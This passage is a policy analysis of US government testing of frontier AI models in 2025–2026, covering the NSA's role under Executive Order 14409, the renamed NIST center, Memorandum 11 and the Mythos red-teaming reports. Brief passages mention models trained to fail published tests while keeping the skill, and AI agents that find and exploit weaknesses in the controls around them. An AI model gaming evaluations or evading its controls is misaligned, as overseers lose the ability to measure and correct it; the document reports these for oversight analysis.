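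The Trump administration put more weight on the Commerce Department's agreements with developers. In July 2025, it pledged to work with technology companies to examine their models for national security risks. The center's May 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI fulfilled that pledge, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. These agreements could provide models for chemical and biological tests, but access doesn't replace the staff and secure facilities the pilot was meant to supply.

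The June 2026 executive order added a voluntary review of the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The review selects models by their cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model that is unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at hacking. In September, Anthropic reported stopping several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons, so evidence of the risk no longer came only from trials and test questions.

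The White House finished the framework for these reviews by early August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or disclose who took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". He did not say whether anyone had tested Astra for nuclear, chemical or biological risks.

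## What became of the NSA's cyber testing role?

In June 2026 the NSA gained a larger role in testing AI models than the 2024 memorandum had given it. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models are good enough at hacking to qualify for a government review before release. It is unconfirmed whether the agency's AI Security Center ever built the classified tests that the memorandum had ordered by 21 February 2025. NSA staff worked with Anthropic's Claude Mythos models in 2026, but the published accounts mostly describe them using the models to look for weaknesses in networks. The accounts include little about whether anyone measured how dangerous the models would be if other people used them.

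### A center for protecting AI

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023, a month before Biden's executive order on AI. He placed it in the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies to protect the defence industry from foreign hackers, according to the Associated Press's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023).

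The NSA's AI Security Center originally worked mostly on protecting AI systems. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Nakasone wanted the center to test AI tools so that national security agencies could adopt them safely, and to help companies guard their intellectual property. A year later, his successor, General Timothy Haugh, described similar priorities, including protecting companies' technology and defending models "to ensure that they're being used properly", according to Clark, in *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*. Haugh also mentioned the NSA's part in understanding what adversaries could do with AI, which is closer to the task that the memorandum gave the center the following month.

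That task required testing how well a model could attack computer networks. In a security test, by contrast, testers attack the model itself, for example by trying to steal its weights, corrupt its training data or trick it into revealing secrets. To test attack capability, they need realistic targets and a good idea of what a hacker could do without the model's help. The NSA has long experience of breaking into foreign networks, so it was well placed to design such tests. But the center would have had to build much of the testing setup from scratch, because its earlier work was on protecting models.

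The two kinds of work support each other. A model that is unusually good at hacking would be especially dangerous if stolen, so the center can use capability tests to identify which companies most need its help with security.

The center changed its name in autumn 2026 and was publishing guidance as the Super Intelligence Security Center by 16 October. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* attributes the change to Executive Order 14434, which directed agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump signed the order in late September, and for now it defines the new term as the same technologies that the old one covered in federal law, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The renaming therefore gave the center no new duties.

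### The capability due in February 2025

The NSA did not have to announce that it had built the tests, and its detailed budget is secret, so official silence is only weak evidence that it did not build them.

Indirect evidence suggests that the NSA could do part of this testing. Its hacking experts helped the institute evaluate OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, so the agency had people who could assess a model's skills. NIST wrote in May 2026 that its agreements with developers supported testing in classified environments. But the o1 work was part of the institute's own unclassified tests, and NIST did not credit the AI Security Center with any particular test.

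A chip shortage is a reason to doubt that the tests were rapid or systematic. By May 2026 the NSA and CIA had too few advanced chips, which limited their ability to test or use the newest models on classified networks, according to a New York Times report summarised in Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*. These networks are disconnected from the public internet for security reasons, so staff can't log in to a company's service. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for suitable facilities and that they ran their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud networks.

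The White House had approved a confidential request for $9 billion to buy chips. Even if Congress had provided the money at once, it would not have ended the shortage quickly, because the newest chips need specially built data centers with liquid cooling and a great deal of electricity. The shortage would not have stopped the center from testing a few models on older machines. Mythos could run on older chips, though it worked better on new ones.

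Executive Order 14409 is also weak evidence that the center had not completed its tests. More than fifteen months after those tests were due, the order directed the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of models. A complete set of tests would have made part of that order redundant. But a new administration may order something again in its own words, and the new order also called for a threshold, which the old one had not.

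By 2025, the NSA could most likely test some models for hacking skills but had no permanent system for regularly testing new ones. Whether it completed the 2024 task is still unconfirmed, because it could have complied without testing any commercial models.

### What the NSA did with Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. British spy agencies also had access, but through the UK AI Security Institute, the civilian testing body.

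Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that in May several people familiar with the matter described the NSA's work as testing. That could mean measuring what Mythos would let a criminal or a hostile state do, which was the memorandum's concern, or using Mythos to test the security of the government's networks. The later reports mostly describe the second.

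The best-known claim came from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. In June he said that General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, had told him Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that a US official then told an editor at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was a red-teaming exercise on internal networks. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) relays a similar account from the Associated Press, in which Mythos found weaknesses in secure government systems during an exercise, though this does not mean that anyone used them to break in.

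Even the more modest account is some evidence of danger, because a model that finds flaws in well-defended networks could presumably find them in a hospital's network. But to estimate the risk of misuse, testers would also need to know how much the NSA's own experts contributed, whether a less skilled person would have succeeded, and whether older tools would have found the same flaws. The published accounts don't include this information. Defense One attributes the work to the agency's red teams and does not mention the AI Security Center.

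The official told The Economist's editor that the red teams' authority to use Mythos came from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access for defenders, which grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. So the red teams did not get Mythos through the memorandum's testing arrangements either. That made their access fragile, and in June parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models.

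The administration later lifted the restrictions. By August the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally, according to New York Times reporting that DiMolfetta describes. Staff were testing the defences of American military networks and how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The work on foreign networks is the clearest example so far of the conflict built into the NSA's position, since the agency was exploring a dangerous capability for its own use while preparing to judge which models were too capable to release without a review.

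### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Before Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, the administration was divided over whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should evaluate models. Defense One reported that Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" to deny the NSA early access but wanted Commerce involved as well. According to CBS News, Trump called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

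Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the new process. They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director. The order does not name the AI Security Center or the institute.

The agencies first had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to assess advanced cyber capabilities. They could share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not describe the tests, so they could range from puzzles like those the institute gave o1 to attacks on a full copy of a company's network.

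The next step was to set the level of capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no number or unclassified description for that level. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order also left unclear what resources the agencies would have for developing the benchmarks.

The NSA's director then makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Defense Department. NIST is not on this list, although the agencies must consult it when designing the process. The wording is slightly ambiguous because "such a determination" follows a sentence about where the threshold should be. On a literal reading, the director sets the threshold and the order does not specify who applies it to each model. DiMolfetta and the law firm Ropes & Gray both read the clause as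 giving the director the decision on individual models. This makes more sense in practice, because a developer can hardly plan around a threshold if nobody is responsible for telling it whether its model crosses it.

Developers join at the fourth step, through a voluntary framework. A company can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". These are organisations such as banks or utilities that would get the model early to strengthen their defences, and the company and the government choose them together.

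The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a company plans to give a model to its partners on 1 November and to everyone on 1 December, the government could have it from 2 October, 60 days before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so the company could also hand over the model on 30 October and still meet the terms of the order.

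The access clause applies to covered models, but the government can't easily decide whether a model is covered without first testing it or relying on the developer's results. Some access must therefore come before the decision, and the order sets no time limit for this earlier access.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. This does not restrict the government's other powers, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic later that month.

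The table compares the new process with the NSA's task under the memorandum.

| | 2024 memorandum | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | The NSA, through the AI Security Center, in coordination with the institute | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA build the process, and the NSA's director makes the determination |
| What they had to produce | A capability for rapid, systematic classified tests | Classified benchmarks, a threshold and a framework for access |
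| Deadline | 21 February 2025 | 1 August 2026 |
| Effect of a high score | A warning through the institute if the danger to public safety was significant | Designation as a covered model and a request for early access |
| Access before release | No period set | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Commerce Department's part | Primary contact for developers, and a right to other agencies' results within 30 days | Consulted through NIST on the design |
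| Developer's duty to take part | None | None |
| Status | Completion unconfirmed, rescinded on 5 June 2026 | Framework completed by early August 2026 |

Under the memorandum, an NSA finding that a model was very good at hacking would have changed nothing for its developer unless an agency also judged the danger significant enough for a warning. The 2026 order puts any model that scores above the threshold in a category with its own procedure.

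Designation also affects who gets to use a model. Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order therefore treats covered models as both possibly dangerous and useful for defence.

### The unpublished framework

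The agencies appear to have met their deadline. A White House official confirmed in early August that the framework was final and that the government would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework is unclassified but unpublished, and that its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

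The White House told developers in August that the framework would leave out open-weight models, DiMolfetta reported. People familiar with the plans also told Politico that the reviews would cover only American developers' top products and exempt lower-cost software, according to Semafor's *View*. The exemption for open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall those models after release. The government can still download and test them then, but attackers will already have access to them.

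The government was already influencing releases before the framework existed. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), a 5 August article by an AI governance consultant, describes about eight weeks of informal practice without published criteria or time limits. During that period, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks, and the export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. De Mooy thinks companies probably cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them. If so, their participation was less voluntary in practice than section 3(c) suggests.

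On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". He said that frontier companies were having many conversations about this, but did not name them or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model. DiMolfetta pointed out that "access" could mean using a company's ordinary service, running a model inside a government network or testing it for security. Kosiba's remark therefore did not show that the new reviews had begun.

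The firmest public sign that companies had used the review process came in September, when Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra. He added that it would become more important to engage closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere", so he evidently saw the civilian testers as part of the same effort. His statement confirms the use of the process by one company. In the remarks that CBS News reported, he did not say how long the review lasted, whether Astra was a covered model, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

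By then the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had written to the White House asking it to publish the framework. The White House did not respond to CBS News's repeated requests for comment.

In October the NSA's center also joined NIST's center and CISA in publishing the voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break their operators' rules. According to the National Law Review, companies are to report incidents and near misses voluntarily to both centers, after making any reports the law requires. Under the practices, companies should expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, and should restart an agent only after checking that stronger controls would have caught the incident. This work is closer to the center's original security work than to scoring models for release, though reports of real incidents could help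 the NSA design harder tests.

The NSA was also due to begin a reorganisation in October that would create a mission center for AI, which was expected to reach full capacity in January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). It is unclear how the older security center would fit into it. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, had 120 days from its creation that month to make recommendations, including on how companies report hacks. In November, Gottheimer's American AI Security Act proposed to make the NSA's reviews compulsory.

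### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The main objection to the new process is that the NSA leads the writing of a secret standard and its director decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outsider with the expertise and access to catch mistakes.

Mistakes are likely in close cases even if everyone acts honestly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benchmark has 100 tasks and the threshold is 50 solved. A model that solves each task with a probability of 47% is below the threshold on average, but its score will vary by about 5 tasks from one run to the next:

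√(100 × 0.47 × 0.53) ≈ 5

Such a model has about a 31% chance of scoring 50 or more in a single run. An outside reviewer would ask how many runs the testers did and how they handle borderline results. The developer may be unable to raise these questions, because it may not know the threshold or its own score.

The NSA's interests strengthen the objection. Designation leads to early access, so an agency that wants access to every model has some reason to set the threshold low. It might also want to keep a newly discovered flaw secret for its own operations, even when fixing the flaw would be better for the developer and the public. There is no public evidence that either has happened with a model under review, but outsiders could not easily tell if it had.

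Hickok (2026) writes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the NSA also helps choose which outside organisations get the most capable models first. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Smaller companies and academic researchers cannot check whether the NSA applies the threshold consistently. Ropes & Gray warns that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will be covered. The public usually gets to comment when federal agencies set standards, but it had no chance to comment on these criteria.

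The federation proposes that the Defense Department choose outside assessors from among the federally funded research and development centers, non-profit organisations that work mainly for the government. Candidates include the MIT Lincoln Laboratory, MITRE's national security center and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure facilities, cleared staff and experience in both AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this with FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors check a product before officials authorise it.

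This would be an improvement, and the federation thinks the extra time and cost would be manageable because the organisations already hold defence contracts. But those contracts are also the proposal's weakness, because an assessor that gets most of its income from the Defense Department is independent of OpenAI but not of the NSA, which is part of the department. It could catch a badly designed test, but it might hesitate to accuse the NSA's director of setting the threshold to suit the agency. An assessor chosen by Congress or NIST would be in a better position to make that accusation.

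The federation's second proposal is that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would describe the function an organisation performs, so a water company, for instance, could see whether it qualified. This could help smaller organisations without contacts at the White House or the AI companies. By De Mooy's count, about 100 organisations had access in August under unpublished criteria.

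### What secrecy protects

Publishing the tests would help attackers. Hickok, though a critic of the order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. If the benchmark included a flaw in the software that controls power stations, every hostile intelligence service could also learn where to look from the published version.

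Published tests are also easy to game. A developer that wanted to avoid a review could train its model to fail them while keeping the underlying skill. The tasks could also end up in the model's training data by accident. NIST's own grading programme avoids this problem by withholding its test data.

Semafor makes a different case for secrecy. It doubts that any agency could certify a model as safe, and sees the reviews mainly as a way to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities. A government would want to keep that head start secret. This is a good argument for classifying the findings, but also for treating the reviews as intelligence gathering. People who hear that a model has been through a government review may reasonably assume that somebody judged it fit for release.

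These arguments justify hiding the test tasks and detailed results, but they are weaker for the threshold. De Mooy points out that export control rules have for decades published unclassified thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its own assessment methods secret. A model has no simple property like key length, so the usual substitute is the amount of computing used in training. De Mooy concedes that a company can stay under such a limit and that more efficient training makes it outdated. A little further training can also add dangerous skills without crossing it, she acknowledges. She would use a published number only as a first screen, alongside direct tests of capability.

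An unclassified description of the threshold might be more useful than a number. The government could announce that it reviews models that can break into a well-defended network without human help, and keep the test networks and passing score secret. This would reveal roughly what level of attack worried the NSA, but American companies already publish much of that information when they explain why they are holding a model back. A developer could guess fairly well whether its next model would qualify for review, but would have no list of tasks to train against.

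Keeping the rules of procedure secret protects almost nothing. De Mooy wants a fixed time limit for reviews. When it expires, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and stated its reasons. Developers would get a written explanation of each decision and could appeal to another authority. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If only two or three companies took part, these figures might reveal which models the government had reviewed. But Altman has already disclosed that it reviewed Astra, and his disclosure gave attackers no information about how to use the model.

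## What happened to the mandate under the Trump administration?

The institute remained industry's official contact for model testing from January 2025 to the end of 2026, but its authority for that role weakened. That authority came from a presidential memorandum until 5 June 2026 and from the Commerce Secretary alone after that. During this period, the institute changed its name twice and lost two directors within about three months. White House officials also took more control over what it published.

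| Period | Name | Source of the contact role |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | AI Safety Institute | The 2024 memorandum |
| June 2025 to 5 June 2026 | CAISI | The memorandum and Commerce Secretary Lutnick |
| 5 June to autumn 2026 | CAISI | Lutnick |
| From autumn 2026 | CAISSI | Lutnick, while a new presidential task force coordinated the government's dealings with AI companies |

### Sixteen months under an inherited memorandum

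Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office and signed Executive Order 14179 three days later. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the new order as telling senior officials to end all the measures Biden's administration had adopted to regulate advanced AI models. NSM-25 was an obvious candidate for the review of Biden's policies that followed, because the revoked order had called for the memorandum. But section 3.3 gave instructions to agencies rather than regulating developers, and companies could refuse a test, so an official could reasonably have thought that the new order didn't require removing it.

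The administration left the memorandum in place for more than sixteen months. Its spring and summer 2025 deadlines therefore still applied to the Commerce Department, although the department's new leaders had little reason to rush tasks that the President might cancel. No public evidence shows that the White House told the institute to meet the deadlines or to ignore them. The institute remained the contact for developers with new models, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued.

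### Lutnick's new center

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. The title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick kept its role as a contact for AI companies, which now rested on his own direction as well as the memorandum. The two instructions agreed at that point, so it made no practical difference which one a company relied on.

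The center's priorities changed more than its role did. NIST still lists the center's tasks, though the list now uses the term "SI" for AI. The center is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks". The list gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, which were three of the four main risks in the memorandum. It omits the fourth, system autonomy, as well as privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. The center may still test autonomy, because the list gives only examples, but after June 2025 a director could drop the subject without contradicting Lutnick.

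Several of the tasks concern foreign AI. The center has to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign systems, and look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and other covert behaviour. It also represents the United States abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The center can do much of its work on foreign models without contacting their developers, since it can download Chinese models with public weights.

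By March 2026, the center's work had five parts, according to a NIST presentation (2026): supporting the adoption of AI in the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. Testing before release could fall under secure deployment, but the list doesn't include it by name.

The center changed less than people outside the government had expected. Axios had reported that it would probably shift from safety to speeding up AI, but later noted that it was still testing models and had asked for public comments on how to deploy AI agents securely. The center also kept working with its British counterpart. NIST's news list includes a joint study by the two, as well as an agreement to support evaluations of AI during procurement with the General Services Administration, which buys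 goods and services for much of the government. Under the 2024 memorandum, agencies had kept responsibility for such evaluations.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House summarises the three pillars of its July 2025 AI Action Plan as faster innovation, American AI infrastructure and leadership in international AI diplomacy. Klare reads the plan as evidence of a hands-off policy, because it presents AI as a race with China and calls for removing regulatory barriers. But under the plan, the center was also to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the developers and with agencies that had expertise in weapons and cyber risks.

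This was close to what the memorandum already required, but the plan set no deadline for a first test and did not require a yearly report to the President. Still, it showed that the new administration wanted some testing for its own reasons, which made the center safer than it had looked in January. If Trump had rescinded NSM-25 in the autumn of 2025, the center's staff could still have cited a current White House policy to support their work.

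The plan also gave NIST a task that the memorandum had not covered. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a talk in May 2026, quotes the plan's request that NIST, "including CAISI", work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards and plans for responding to AI incidents. This led to the practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026.

### Two directors and three new agreements

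Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, directed the center for four days in April 2026. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that the White House asked Burns to resign once it realised where he had worked. *The Wall Street Journal* reported, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that some officials thought the administration's feud with the company motivated the decision.

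His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and later worked at the research organisation MITRE. He was director when NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. The center could now arrange pre-release tests with five leading developers, under both Lutnick's instructions and the memorandum.

The government has not published the renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear which terms changed, but NIST described their purpose differently. In 2024 it presented the first agreements as research on safety and ways to reduce risk. In its 2026 announcement, NIST also mentioned product improvements, but added that the agreements would help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". A company might worry about its test results being used for that purpose,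 since officials could want to compare its unreleased model with its rivals' models.

The announcement came one day after reports that the administration was considering more oversight of new models, possibly including clearance before release. Axios called the new agreements a sharp change from an approach that favoured rapid innovation without guardrails. Klare attributes the wider policy change to evidence of AI systems getting around their controls, the dispute with Anthropic, and the hacking ability of Claude Mythos.

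Fall's dealings with developers soon went beyond testing. After the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, he discussed restoring access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models with the company's senior executives, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* The 2024 memorandum had made the institute a contact for testing, not export controls, so these talks suggest that the center had become useful to the administration as a general channel to at least one developer.

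Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the beginning that his appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of the center while continuing to run the agency. He had spent several weeks looking at candidates for the permanent post, but it was still vacant in early November.

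### The memorandum that replaced NSM-25

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, while Fall was still director. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) contains the full public text, which also cancels the guidance associated with NSM-25. The memorandum required a classified annex by 3 September, so the public text may not cover everything the President ordered.

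Trump's memorandum never mentions the Commerce Department, NIST or the center, and it does not call for testing commercial models for dangers to the public before their release. The Commerce Secretary is also not among the fifteen officials it is addressed to. That omission proves little by itself, because the NSA's director isn't on the list either but receives several tasks.

The table compares the two memorandums with the role that Lutnick gave the center.

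| | 2024 memorandum | Lutnick's direction | Memorandum 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry's contact | The institute, for voluntary testing | The center, for testing, joint research and best practices | No single contact |
| Testing before release | At least two models by April 2025, and a permanent capability | Voluntary agreements, with no number or date | No such task |
| Main concern of the tests | Misuse and autonomy | Demonstrable national security risks, including those of foreign systems | Whether the government's own AI is dependable and secure |
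| NSA's AI Security Center | Classified tests of hacking ability | No role specified | Partnerships to protect companies' AI |
| Commerce Department | Responsible for the institute's tasks | Runs the center | Not mentioned |

The many testing provisions in Memorandum 11 cover AI that the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other security bodies use themselves. These systems must perform as required under given conditions (reliability), keep working outside the conditions their operators intended (robustness), let people shape their behaviour towards given objectives (steerability), and let people monitor and correct them (controllability). The NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard methods for such tests. The agencies were also to plan a test range for national security uses, if Congress provided the money.

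Such tests would be a poor substitute for those in the 2024 memorandum, because they don't measure what a stranger could do with the public version of a model.

Memorandum 11 took away NIST's job of testing frontier models for misuse on behalf of the whole government, and assigned it to nobody. Executive Order 14409 had given one part of that work, the review of hacking ability, to a group of agencies led in practice by the NSA. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the change differently in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary by Nguyen and Horowitz. He writes that Biden's approach sent frontier model testing through a civilian standards body, while Trump's brings testing in-house and makes it a condition of government contracts. This is only partly right, because the 2024 memorandum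 had already left it to each agency to judge whether a model was suitable for its own work, so Memorandum 11 did not take that job from NIST.

The NSA's center, the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The listed threats include "distillation", in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers. The partners may share intelligence on threats, help vet staff, improve the security of data centers and run joint red-team exercises.

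Those exercises are the closest Memorandum 11 comes to the old testing tasks. A company could let the NSA try to steal or trick its unreleased model, and the agency would learn something about the model's abilities. But the stated purpose is to protect the technology, and the clause doesn't require the partners to measure what an attacker could do with the model.

The text asks agencies to "coordinate and deconflict" their dealings with companies "when practicable". Under the 2024 memorandum, a company knew which agency to contact first. It could now end up discussing the same model with the NSA, the Energy Department and the Commerce Department, with only this loose instruction to prevent duplicate requests.

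An exception in Memorandum 11 could help testing continue during a political dispute. The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, a rule that Nguyen and Horowitz connect with Anthropic. But agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements." The Energy Department could therefore keep testing Claude for nuclear risks even if it had to stop using Claude for everything else, provided that the department's head reported the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

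The White House said it replaced NSM-25 because the old memorandum burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. Neither reason is an objection to voluntary testing by the Commerce Department. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the new rules for security agencies. The administration has not publicly explained why it left the center out. It may have wanted to replace the whole document and thought that its executive order covered the testing of new models well enough.

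### The halt to public reports

In the week after Trump signed the executive order, White House officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The *Journal* article in Hindustan Times attributes this to people familiar with the matter and names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda and working closely together. Her quoted statement neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

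Officials had also told the center to remove the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to the same article. The announcement was the clearest public record of how many evaluations the center had done and the terms on which it received models. Copies remain on press release services. There is no public evidence that the agreements ended, and the center continued to evaluate models and work with other agencies internally.

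The center still published some of its work. On 17 July it released a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. It also seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting jailbreaks and attacks that take control of an AI agent, though NIST added that people who run the model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

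The report included a chart of the most capable American and Chinese models over time. On its scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model 400 points above one that solves half of a set of tasks would be expected to solve about 91% of them. The chart shows that the center was still publishing measurements of American models a month after the reported halt, at least for comparison with Chinese ones.

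The practices for AI incidents followed in October. No separate assessment of a new American model is publicly known from this period, and Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. Most likely, the halt applied mainly to American models or the White House allowed some exceptions, but the available evidence doesn't show which.

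Before June 2026, a missing report from the center could mean that it had not tested a model, that the company's secrets were involved, or that the staff had been too busy to write one. After that, it could also mean that the White House had prevented publication.

### Another name, and supervisors in the White House

Trump's order of 29 September 2026 on the term "super intelligence" also barred agencies from publicly acknowledging the change, according to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, an article about NASA's efforts to comply. The next day, NIST edited its general AI page, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*. By 12 October, Reuters was calling the center CAISSI. This renaming was much less important than the one in 2025, when Lutnick also gave the center new priorities.

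The Super Intelligence Force, created on 4 October, had more effect on the contact role. Trump wanted it to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. The force was to report directly to Trump and his chief of staff.

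Trump did not cancel the center's role when he announced the force. The center could still arrange tests while the force handled general policy. But a company that disagreed with the center about access to a model could now take the matter to officials who can speak directly to the President.

Eight days later, a report described a plan to put three of the center's senior officials under Cairncross and Kratsios at the White House. A White House official justified the plan by saying that there had been problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI. The three officials' names were not public.

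The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former government officials said the administration had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office they did not identify. This may be the same plan at a different stage, or an alternative to a formal move. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the center. There is no public evidence that the three officials had moved by the end of the year.

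If staff formally transfer, it is clear who gives them instructions. If they stay at the Commerce Department and report informally to the White House, Raman and Lutnick remain officially responsible for decisions that someone else may have made. A company might also wonder whether the center's assurance of confidentiality covers the officials now receiving its reports.

Later that month, Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, replaced Cairncross, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. A person familiar with the change said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Stephen Miller had by then become White House chief of staff, so one of the two people the Super Intelligence Force was supposed to report to had also changed. It is unclear whether Davies took over Cairncross's part in managing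 the center.

In late November, NIST's website still described the center as industry's primary point of contact. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues reported that the incoming Democratic majorities in Congress planned to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, among other subjects. Those inquiries could produce information about the center's unpublished tests, but none had yet done so.

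### The argument for putting security officials in charge

Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security. Mythos made their case much stronger. A civilian tester can give a model hacking puzzles, but security agencies know more about the defences of important networks and the foreign hackers who might attack them. The agencies can also act on what they learn. If a test shows that a model can break into a widely used system, someone has to warn the owners and perhaps prepare the armed forces, and a standards agency can do little of that itself.

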